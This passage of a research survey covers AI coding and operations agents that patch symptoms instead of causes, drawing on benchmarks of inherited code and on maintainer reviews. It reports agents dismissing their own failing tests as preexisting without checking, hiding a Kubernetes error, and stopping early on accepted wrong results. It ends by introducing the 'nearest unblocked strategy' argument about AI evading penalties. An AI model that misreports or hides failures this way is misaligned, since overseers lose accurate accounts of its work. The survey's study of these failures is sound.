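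The agents often reached relevant code but misjudged what it had to guarantee. Depending on the agent, the researchers attributed 9% to 20% of failed repairs to editing the wrong location. In 27% to 44% of failures, the patch kept the program working but left an attack open, and in 11% to 25%, it stopped the attacks but broke legitimate uses.

The agents may also have scored low because these repairs were larger and therefore harder. The maintainers' patches for these vulnerabilities had a median length of 43 lines, compared with 14 for the other group. The researchers also chose their two detailed examples from the categories with the worst results, and they inferred how the agents saw the problem from the patches they wrote. An agent might understand the danger and still write a word filter because it is quick. Asking each agent to state the problem before it started work would help to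 separate these explanations.

### Diagnosing failures in IT operations

People who run large computer systems face the same difficulty, since a fault in one service often shows up as errors in another. The original *ITBench* tested agents on realistic operations work, and they resolved only 11.4% of its reliability problems. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) adapted it to test diagnosis but not repair. Each of its 59 incidents is a saved record of alerts, logs and settings from a system running on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. The agent has to name the components that caused the incident.

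In one incident, users see errors from a website's frontend, the part they interact with. The cause is a network rule that blocks all of the frontend's ports. An agent that blamed the frontend would be naming the symptom.

An agent scores zero on an incident if it misses any of the causes. If it finds them all, its score is the share of the components it named that were causes. When the test launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page put GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. On incidents with a single cause, an agent that always found it but also named one symptom each time would score 50%, so a score of 50% doesn't necessarily mean the agent diagnosed half of the incidents.

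In the benchmark's launch results, longer investigations did not lead to better scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%. Artificial Analysis and IBM explain that agents which investigated too much tended to add wrong answers. Some of these were symptoms, and others were earlier in the causal chain than the official cause, such as the tool the experimenters used to create the fault. In a sense, the agent was right to name the tool, because it did cause the incident. The benchmark stops the chain one step later, so its scores depend on a choice about where to stop tracing causes, which safety researchers also argue about.

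Other operations tests suggest why agents go wrong. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), agents sometimes mistook the component with the most conspicuous alerts for the cause. They could also create misleading evidence, for example by testing a connection on the wrong port and treating the resulting error as part of the incident. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that resembles PatchAgent's drift. The agent reached the faulty service but didn't look at its performance data, then returned to the symptom and blamed the service where it appeared.

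Agents can also name the right component without working out how it caused the failure. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) created faults deliberately so they could trace how each one spread. Across 11 models, agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases but connected it to the symptom through a verified chain of effects in only 61.5%. Roughly one in five correct answers therefore lacked a sound explanation. The agents found the exact set of causes in 20.7% of cases.

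*DataTrace* (2026) cites a study in which 0.5% to 23.2% of passing runs, depending on the model, reached a correct patch through chaotic or unverified work. Such a patch is as useful as any other correct patch, but it gives less reason to trust the agent with the next bug.

Restoring a service and diagnosing its failure are also partly separate skills. *SREGym* (2026) grades them separately, and agents diagnosed the failure correctly in 38.1% to 72.6% of cases and restored service in 40.4% to 78.5%. When the researchers added distracting noise, every agent's diagnoses got worse, while its success at restoring service held up better. Some agents may have corrected a wrong theory after their first repair failed, and others may have found a working repair without a correct theory. Either outcome is welcome in an emergency, but in the second case the operator still doesn't know what to prevent.

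### Mistakes that nobody planted

FixedBench's false premise is easy to check because it is a single claim, that the bug exists, and one run of the program may be enough to refute it. The library's missing reminders would be a harder case because every check on mail delivery would find no fault, so an agent that passed every task in FixedBench could still fail it.

Agents also adopt false premises that no experimenter gave them. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by agents working at a command line and looked for the error that decided each failure. The most common trigger, at 30.7%, was an unverified assumption about the task or the computer the agent was using. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions between developers and agents. Wrong diagnoses made up 11.56% of the problems it recorded, and in 41% of those, the agent had settled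 too quickly on a plausible explanation.

In both studies, something eventually exposed the mistake, such as a failed task or a developer's complaint. Both would probably have missed a mistake if the developer had shared the agent's false premise and the tests had passed. Experiments with planted premises avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the right answer from the start, but they can include only the kinds of mistake the experimenter thinks to plant.

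## Experiments in which agents inherit their own work

A symptom patch may cause problems only later, when someone builds on it. Most of the experiments so far could not show this, because each run started from code that a project's developers had written, and the evaluator discarded the agent's patch after grading it. To test whether symptom patches cause later problems, an evaluator has to keep the agent's changes and start the agent's next task from them.

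When tasks are chained together, a drop in performance between an agent's first task and its third is hard to interpret. The agent's own earlier code may be getting in the way, or the third task may be harder.

### The same task from two histories

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these explanations by giving agents the same later task from two starting points. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks, based on changes that developers made to 50 real Python projects. Each agent attempts every later task twice, once starting from the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once from its own. The instructions, limits and hidden tests are identical in both runs, so a consistent difference must come from the inherited code.

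Pan and colleagues also applied the developers' solutions in order and confirmed that the resulting code passed the tests from every earlier task, except a few that later changes had deliberately made obsolete. So if one of the remaining tests fails during the experiment, the agent's code is the cause.

Five coding systems were each run with two models (GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash), giving 1,996 pairs of runs. The solve rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents started from their own work, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because on the first task, where both runs started from the same code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction. The gap was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third.

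It grew to 14.0 points when Pan and colleagues counted a task as resolved only if the tests from all earlier tasks also passed. The table uses this stricter measure and groups the pairs by the code that the agent inherited from itself.

| Agent's inherited code | Pairs | Resolved from developers' history | Resolved from own history | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | –14.0 |
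| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | –21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes them, and the next task isn't already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

In about two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's own code was already failing an earlier test, and agents almost never fixed it. This is partly because of how success was defined, since the agent had to repair a failure that nobody had told it about. But agents also solved the new task, judged on its own, 7.6 points less often in these cases, so the inherited failures interfered with other work.

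When the inherited code passed every earlier test, the disadvantage disappeared. The last row excludes 10 pairs in which the agent's earlier work had already solved the next task and 18 that the researchers couldn't check. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference runs from –0.5 to +6.1 points, which is consistent with anything from a very small disadvantage to a moderate advantage.

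The 619 pairs in that row were easier than the rest. Agents resolved 54.3% of them when starting from the developers' history, compared with 23.7% of the tasks in the failing group. An agent's code is most likely to pass every earlier test when the earlier tasks were simple, so the result is weaker evidence about the code agents write when they are struggling.

Not every inherited failure was a symptom patch. In 28% of them, the agent had produced no valid change. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched interfaces, some of which may reflect the developers' preferences. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, which is the closest match to a symptom patch. When Pan and colleagues looked only at this last group, agents that started from their own history still solved the new task 4.4 percentage points less often.

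### How one mistake became two

One of the 50 projects, python_unidiff, is a library for reading diffs, text files that list the lines changed between two versions of a program. The first task was to add a function that reads a diff from a string. The developers wrapped the string in `StringIO`, a Python tool that makes text behave like an open file, so the library could read it as usual. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running the DeepSeek model, instead used `splitlines`, which splits the text into lines and drops the characters that mark where each line ends. Its function failed the hidden tests.

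The second task was to make the constructor of the library's main class accept strings too. The same agent used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it found its earlier use of `splitlines` and copied it. The new function failed for the same reason as the old one, which the agent left unchanged.

The library now had the same error in two places, and fixing one would not fix the other. The agent had treated its own earlier code as a guide to how the library worked. It could probably have caught the mistake by reading the same diff once from a file and once from a string, then comparing the results.

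In a second case, an agent's code passed its tests but led to failures on a later task. The agent had to make parse_crontab, a library that reads timetables for scheduled jobs, work with Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The project's developers defined the missing name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced only the uses of `xrange` that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. Later commits from the project's history added code that used `xrange` again, and on the third task the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests because the name was undefined.

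The agent had fixed the places where the symptom appeared but not the general condition. But replaying history may overstate the damage. The developers wrote the later code knowing that their own definition was there. Anyone who had added that code to the agent's version would probably have seen the error the first time they ran it.

In 36 of the 619 pairs, only the run from the developers' history succeeded, and in 53, only the run from the agent's history did. Pan and colleagues tested whether six properties of the earlier change, including its size and complexity, predicted harm to the next task. None clearly did, though 36 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. The agent's earlier work was more likely to help when it had edited functions that the next task needed to change.

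### Failures that agents don't notice

SWE-Maintain's two models are not among the strongest now available, but newer models show a similar pattern. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 software features that each grew over 2 to 10 stages. Each agent kept the same session throughout, so it had a record of its earlier work, but nobody told it whether a stage had passed.

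Agents met the next stage's new requirements 70.2% of the time after a stage that passed and 22.6% of the time after one that failed. Differences in feature difficulty could produce this gap without any inherited damage, so the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same feature. The rates were still 72.6% and 29.0%. Stronger agents are more likely to pass both stages, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inherited code as cleanly as SWE-Maintain does.

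In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, which suggests that detection is the main obstacle. In 321 of the 367 stages where the agent's own last test failed, it dismissed the failure as unrelated or preexisting. It had checked this by running the test on the earlier code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

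In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five agents tasks that another agent had already attempted and submitted as complete, although its work failed the hidden tests. Each new agent saw the original request and the modified code, with no hint that anything was wrong. On one set of programming tasks, the agents' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 points lower than when they started from clean code.

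The inherited work was usually close to correct, with the median attempt already passing 98.4% of the hidden tests. Yet in 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the start. Li and colleagues call this "acceptance bias", because the agents relied on the existing work to decide what remained to be done instead of checking it against the request. Gloaguen and colleagues' agents behaved similarly when they inherited a weaker model's wrong patch. Agents can evidently do worse when they start from a nearly correct repair than when they start without one.

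*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) used larger assignments of 5 to 15 steps and gave agents two to four hours for each step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in only 18.5% of its attempts. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's program returned "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. The agent accepted the result because the inherited code did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. Zeng and colleagues have not yet run the later steps from a correct starting point, so they can't say how much of the difference comes from inherited errors and how much from difficult assignments.

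Other sequential benchmarks have produced similar results. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) found that grading changes one at a time overstated success by up to 20 points compared with grading them in chains. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), which has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds, also reports that single-round scores can overstate reliability. *SWE-Chain* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2026) carries an agent's code forward through successive upgrades of a software package, and *EvoClaw* carries it through a series of development milestones.

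### Programs that agents build from nothing

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents write whole programs and then keep extending them, whereas in SWE-Maintain an agent makes small changes to a program that people designed. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent starts a new session with its existing code and a description of what the program must now do. The description covers only the program's external behaviour, so the agent has to choose the internal design and build on it at later checkpoints.

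One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. At first the tool has to handle only Python files and simple text patterns. Later checkpoints add other languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic edits. An agent that designed its first version only for Python may have to rewrite much of it.

Orlanski and colleagues measured the quality of the code separately from whether it worked. Their first measure, erosion, shows how far a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a function and rises with each decision point, such as an "if". The second measure, verbosity, shows how much of the code is wasteful or repeated:

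- Mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
- Erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions
- Verbosity = lines that are wasteful, duplicated or both ÷ all lines of code

For example, a function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. A function with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines has a mass of 25. A program made of the first function and two like the second has an erosion of 200/250, or 0.8. To find wasteful lines, the researchers wrote 137 rules based on patterns they had seen in agents' code and on common advice to programmers.

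A command-line program that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote is an example of erosion. Its main function grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 by the eighth checkpoint. The agent had replaced a standard Python tool for reading options with its own loop, which repeated nearly the same pair of branches for each of seven options. It never moved the repeated code into a shared function.

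Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts at a problem and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the first and the last.

No agent completed every checkpoint of any problem. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints on the strict measure, which requires a program to pass all current and earlier tests. This score exaggerates how badly the programs worked, because a single early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. The same agent passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the description states or shows, at 66.8% of checkpoints.

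Newer models have barely improved on the strict score. The best score on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a page of more recent results, is 16.33% (32 of 196 checkpoints), by GPT-6 Astra at a very high effort setting. GPT-5.5 got 29.

### Comparing agents with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from the history of each.

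| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Rise in verbosity per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

Human-written code also tends to get more verbose over time, so it differs from agents' code more in the speed of the change than in its direction. The speeds are hard to compare, however, because each checkpoint adds a substantial feature to a small, young program, while many of the human projects are large and mature. A single change barely affects an average over a million lines.

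The agents' instructions may also have made their code look worse. The standard prompt told them to write a program that met the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." With a prompt that asked for clean code, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human figure. The finding that agents' code is twice as eroded as people's therefore applies to agents whose prompts don't ask for clean code.

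Newer models may do better on verbosity without such a prompt. Snorkel AI's page lists a verbosity of 0.158 for GPT-6 Astra's best run, lower than the human average, although its erosion was still 0.559. The comparison is rough because the page describes a longer list of rules for wasteful code than the paper does. The page also gives only averages, which don't show whether the newer models' code declines more slowly.

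### Why better prompts don't slow the decline

The researchers tried two alternative prompts with three GPT models. The "anti-slop" prompt listed bad habits to avoid, such as oversized functions and unnecessary checks. The "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards. Both produced cleaner code from the start, but quality still fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points at each checkpoint.

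A likely reason is that these instructions mainly affect the code an agent is currently writing. At the first checkpoint, that is the whole program. Later, the agent adds to existing code, and the easiest place for a new case is often inside a function that handles similar ones. To stop that function from growing, the agent would have to reorganise working code, which takes effort, risks breaking something, and earns no credit on the hidden tests.

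The anti-slop prompt may have contributed, because from the second checkpoint onwards it instructed agents to focus only on the new features. But the plan-first prompt included an instruction to refactor (reorganise code without changing what it does) at every checkpoint, and the decline continued there too. Orlanski and colleagues did not test these explanations. In the one exception they found, GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that was cleaner at the end than at the start.

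Although the code was cleaner, strict scores fell by an average of 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt. Both prompts raised costs by about 12%. Each combination was run only once, so some of the drop in scores could be chance.

### Does worse structure make later work fail?

The results of the two main experiments seem to conflict. Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage to building on agents' code that passes all earlier tests, and conclude that the technical debt agents leave behind is mostly unrepaired failures. Orlanski and colleagues found that the structure of agents' code gets steadily worse, and warn that pass rates can hide this.

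Much of the disagreement comes from the groups measuring different things. SWE-Maintain records whether the next task succeeds, while erosion and verbosity describe the code itself. In Orlanski and colleagues' data, the two are only weakly related. Erosion had a correlation of –0.018 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (0 means no relationship and –1 a perfect inverse one) and 0.167 with the cost of that checkpoint. The number of lines in the program predicted both better, with correlations of –0.212 and 0.502. Over the few checkpoints in these problems, then, more eroded programs were hardly more likely to fail at the next checkpoint.

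Poorly structured code may make agents use more resources before it makes them fail. An exploratory analysis in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that agents reviewing such code took more turns and read more text without raising more comments. Pan and colleagues found almost no similar increase. On the 325 tasks that agents resolved from both histories, the agents used only about 3% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) when working from their own code. The rising cost in SlopCodeBench doesn't establish whether poor structure increases resource use, because the programs were growing and the later requirements may have been harder.

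SWE-Maintain also gave bad structure little chance to do harm. Its median project had 1,744 lines, and the developers' median change touched 17. Two changes of that size would alter about 2% of such a project, so even on the third task the agent worked mostly with the developers' design. In SlopCodeBench, the agent wrote all the code, and a design that is clumsy throughout probably does much more harm than two clumsy additions.

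The sequences in SWE-Maintain were also short, with only two later tasks each, compared with three to eight checkpoints in SlopCodeBench. *FeatureArc* offers a partial check, because its features had up to ten stages and its changes were much larger, with a median of 426 lines per stage in the developers' versions. When agents had passed every earlier stage, they passed between 66.6% and 77.7% of the next ones, with no downward trend. This supports Pan and colleagues. But runs that reach a fourth stage without a failure probably involve stronger agents and easier features, which could hide a gradual decline.

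On present evidence, Pan and colleagues are probably right about the short term, where undetected failures do far more damage than untidy code. Their result does not extend to a large program that agents have written and maintained for years. Shastry and colleagues found that agents' code was more complex than developers' code and carried more technical debt (extra work that shortcuts create later), even when it resolved the issue. This debt could matter later, as it does in the capability trap, but nobody has shown this yet. A more direct test would run SlopCodeBench's later checkpoints twice, starting once from the agent's code and once from a well-structured program with the same behavior.

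### Counting returning causes

Neither SWE-Maintain nor SlopCodeBench counts how often the same cause recurs. SWE-Maintain records python_unidiff as two failed tasks, and its score does not show that one mistake caused both. SlopCodeBench reruns its earlier tests, but a test that fails at three checkpoints in a row could be failing because of one old fault or three new ones. Both benchmarks would miss a sibling failure on an input that no test covers.

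*FeatureArc* comes closer. Three language models examined the record of each failed later stage and attributed 72.9% of the failures wholly or partly to earlier defects. A human reviewer who independently labelled a sample agreed with them. This measures how far old errors spread, but not how often an agent repairs an error, has the repair accepted and then meets the same cause again.

In the "fixes that fail" pattern and the toy model, returning failures prompt the next patch. That can't happen in any of the three experiments, because nobody tells the agent that its earlier work has failed. The experiments show that agents build on their own mistakes without noticing them. Testing whether agents would go on patching the same cause requires a different experiment, in which users keep complaining.

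## Human review and records of agents in use

In real projects, people can tell an agent that its repair has failed, which nobody did in the experiments on inherited code. An agent usually submits a repair as a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers can discuss, reject or merge. Maintainers may notice faults that the tests miss, and the project's later history may show whether a merged repair lasted.

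### Patches that passed the tests but not the review

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared test results with human review on a small scale. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and found that none was fit to merge as it stood, including the four that had passed the tests.

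Only one of those four patches had a fault in its core behaviour. All four lacked adequate tests, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one. With so few patches the proportions are unreliable, but most of what the tests missed was unfinished work rather than symptom-patching.

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the Python projects in SWE-bench. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues, and decided whether they would merge each one. In its main analysis, METR used patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and assumed that maintainers would reject any that had failed. It asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write them properly.

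The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as the human baseline and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark score, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

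The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch, but they could have recognised human patches that were already in their project, or guessed from the style that a model had written others. The comparison favoured people in one respect, since human developers can usually revise their work after a review and the agents had a single attempt.

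Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The reason closest to symptom-patching was that the patch did not solve the reported problem. Other patches broke unrelated code, or worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus wrote more patches that passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but maintainers rejected many of the additional ones for quality alone. The 24-point gap therefore does not measure how often agents patch symptoms. All five models are also well out of date, and newer ones may do better.

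### A Kubernetes error that every agent hid

A case report from 2026 shows in more detail what reviewers object to. An engineer writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of nine Kubernetes bugs that contributors were already fixing. The agent tried to fix each bug in three set-ups, where it could only search an index of the code, only read the files, or do both. The engineer compared its patches with the contributors' pull requests.

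Pull request 134540 concerned a timing problem when Kubernetes attaches storage to a program. One step could fail with an error because something it was trying to create already existed. The contributors' fix returned the error to the function that called the step and changed that function to tolerate this particular error. In all three set-ups, the agent instead suppressed the error where it arose, so the calling function never received it.

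The engineer describes the result as functionally similar but architecturally wrong. Both versions stop the failure, but the agent's version treats the error as unimportant for every caller. If another part of Kubernetes relied on that error, the patch would have hidden it, much like the silent errors in the Linux patches. The engineer doesn't identify such a caller, so this may be poor design rather than a symptom patch.

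A clearer case of a sibling failure left in place came from another bug, which put container records in the wrong order when the computer's clock moved backwards. Two pieces of code sorted the records, and the agent that could only search the index corrected one and missed the other.

The five-minute limit on each run explains little of the results, since only one of the 27 runs reached it and the average was under two and a half minutes in every set-up. The agent tended to stop once the immediate problem appeared solved. It did well in all three set-ups when the bug report named the file, the function and the expected behaviour, which suggests that deciding how far a repair should extend was harder than writing it. However, this is one engineer's test of one model, and the pull requests used as the standard were still open and could have changed.

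### What a merge or a rejection tells an overseer

Large collections of pull requests contain far more decisions than METR could commission, but often lack the reasons for them. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) found that projects had closed 46% of 3,225 bug fixes from four agents without merging them. The researchers read the discussions of 306 of the rejected fixes.

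| Reason for closing the pull request | Share of 306 |
|---|---|
| No clear reason | 49.3% |
| Nobody had worked on it for some time | 17.3% |
| The agent failed or became unreachable | 7.5% |
| Automated builds or tests failed | 6.9% |
| Another pull request replaced it | 5.9% |
| The fix was incorrect or incomplete | 5.6% |
| The project solved the issue another way | 2.6% |

The remaining reasons were rarer. Some of the pull requests rejected without explanation may also have been bad repairs, so 5.6% is not a reliable estimate of how many were. But an overseer who counted every rejection as a failed repair would include many pull requests that nobody had judged on their merits.

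Merge records can also overstate agents' success. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, reran 30 merged pull requests in which agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that its tests didn't cover.

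The nine failed fixes left the program slow, so they had not removed even the symptom. Replaying a crash would have exposed the equivalent mistake in a crash repair, but confirming a gain in speed takes careful, repeated measurements. Maintainers may have relied partly on reputation instead. The 30 fixes came from a larger set of 1,262, in which the acceptance rate rose from between 31% and 37% to 70% as an agent's track record in the project improved. Agents with good records may also have written better fixes, although Qi and colleagues found that the content they coded differed little between accepted and rejected fixes.

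### Following code after the merge

Several studies have looked for problems after code was merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) searched for later pull requests that corrected an earlier one. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) searched for reverts, which undo earlier work. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects for up to a year. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed lines in 215 projects and tested how much the results depended on the method.

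| Study | What it measured | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests that needed a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Kraishan | Pull requests with a revert recorded within 90 days | Codex 6.1%, Claude Code 10.5%, Cursor 11.4%, Copilot 12.5%, Devin 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines that a bug fix changed within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
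| Rahman and colleagues | Share of later changes that fixed a defect | About 24% | About 24% |

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues made the most direct attempt to link repairs to the changes that needed them. For each agent's pull request, they first looked for later fixes that edited any of the same files. Two researchers judged a sample of these pairs and a language model judged the rest, accepting a pair only if the later change corrected something the earlier one had introduced. Across the full set, 22.9% of pull requests had a possible follow-up fix but only 4.5% had a confirmed one, so a shared file is weak evidence that a later change repaired an earlier one.

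Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). For agents' pull requests, the original agent opened about 70% of these fixes. This resembles the loop in "fixes that fail", but the sample included new features as well as repairs, and a follow-up fix could correct a new bug rather than one the agent had already tried to repair. The search also missed fixes that came after 30 days or changed only other files.

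Kraishan's figures are harder to interpret. The study searched the change history of each pull request's most-edited file for messages about reverts, so it could have counted reversals of someone else's work on that file. Most of the Codex pull requests also came from projects outside the group that supplied the human ones. In addition, people choose which tasks to give an agent, and if they gave Codex small, well-defined tasks, a low revert rate would partly reflect that choice. Task choice also affects the other comparisons, even those within a single project.

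Xia and Miller found no significant difference overall in how often later changes modified lines written by agents and lines written by people. But changes that corrected defects, including bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, affected agents' lines at a 49% higher rate (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%). The rate of reverts alone did not differ significantly. Agents' code also needed more maintenance, relative to people's, in projects that merged more pull requests without review, about 6% more for each increase of 10 percentage points in unreviewed merges. Weak review might let bad code through, but projects that skip reviews may also differ in other ways.

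Rahman and colleagues question the finding about defects because it depends on how researchers identify bug fixes. Xia and Miller mostly used keywords and prefixes in the description of each change, with a language model for unclear cases. Rahman and colleagues show that keyword rules counted a code style change in one project as a defect repair because its description began with "fix:". When they used language models instead and corrected for the models' errors, the share of changes that fixed defects was almost the same for agents' and people's code.

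This doesn't settle the matter, because Xia and Miller's labels agreed very closely with a person's on a sample of 100 changes, and the two studies covered different projects and periods. The results for Devin also depended on the statistical method. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses comparing Devin's code with human code across projects found that later changes modified Devin's code sooner. Only three found this after allowing for how often lines in the same project change together.

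The label "agent" is also imprecise. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab checked 325 merged pull requests that a widely used dataset attributes to agents. An agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, an agent and a person had both contributed in 22%, and a person had done all the work in 6%. Developers may also use AI without recording it, so some code labeled "human" may be partly written by AI. Both kinds of mislabeling would tend to make agents and people look more alike than they are.

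### Why these records don't count returning causes

None of these studies measures how often a failure returns from the same cause after a project has accepted a repair. They also don't track bug reports that users reopen, which would be a simpler sign that a repair had failed.

One obstacle is that projects rarely record how changes relate to one another. In *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix*, Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) found that later work referred to only 4.2% of 33,596 pull requests by agents. Agents made 88 references to agents' pull requests, 68% of them to correct, undo or retire the earlier work. That share is high, but the number of references is very small, and even a reference with the text "fixes the previous change" may not record whether the two failures had a common cause.

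Automated scans don't fill this gap. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) compared 1,210 merged bug fixes with the code before them to find new quality problems, not to check whether the original bug came back. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) checked whether warnings introduced by AI-written changes were still in the latest version of the code. According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 22.7% were. But the method counts a warning as gone even if a different one appears later, so a patch that replaced one symptom with another would look like a success.

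*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) comes closest to a record of recurrence. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi logged 118 mistakes by AI agents that edited one person's private collection of documents and scripts, mostly over six weeks. After a fix, the same kind of failure came back in 39 cases and did not return for at least a week in 8. In the other 71, too little time had passed or the records didn't show what happened. The recurrence rate could therefore be from 33% to 93%.

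Out-of-date documentation accounted for 48 of the 118 failures. In September, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added an automatic check for files that had to change together. Documents then began to give the wrong number of scripts, which new checks caught in early October. References to scripts that no longer existed came next and needed another fix six days later. Each check dealt with one form of the problem, but the documents probably still repeated facts that could change elsewhere. However, 35 of the 48 failures were found in a single day of auditing, so some apparent recurrences may have been old errors that nobody had noticed.

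The log groups failures by kind, not by cause. To test whether particular fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past situations with and without the fix and ran each version three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks. In three of those four, the old failure didn't occur even without the fix, perhaps because the model was newer than the one that had made the mistake. In the fourth, the wrong counts returned when the check was missing, and the check caught them every time. Someone who saw only that the other three failures never came back might have wrongly credited their fixes.

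## When the thing being repaired is an AI model's behaviour

Each check in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's log caught one form of an agent's mistakes without changing the underlying model. Developers who correct the model itself can also remove either a symptom or its cause.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example. The company's models had begun to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the increase with GPT-5.4 was bigger. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. During training, a reward meant to encourage that personality had scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The habit then spread to answers given without the personality.

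OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had it but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had started before anyone found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5 in Codex that suppressed the goblins. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, so the stopgap did not displace the lasting repair, as it would in "shifting the burden". The account gives no results from a model trained after those changes.

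### The nearest unblocked strategy

Repair is harder when developers penalize a behaviour but leave in place the reason the AI chose it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that the AI will then tend to pick the most similar behaviour that escapes the penalty. The argument has five steps:

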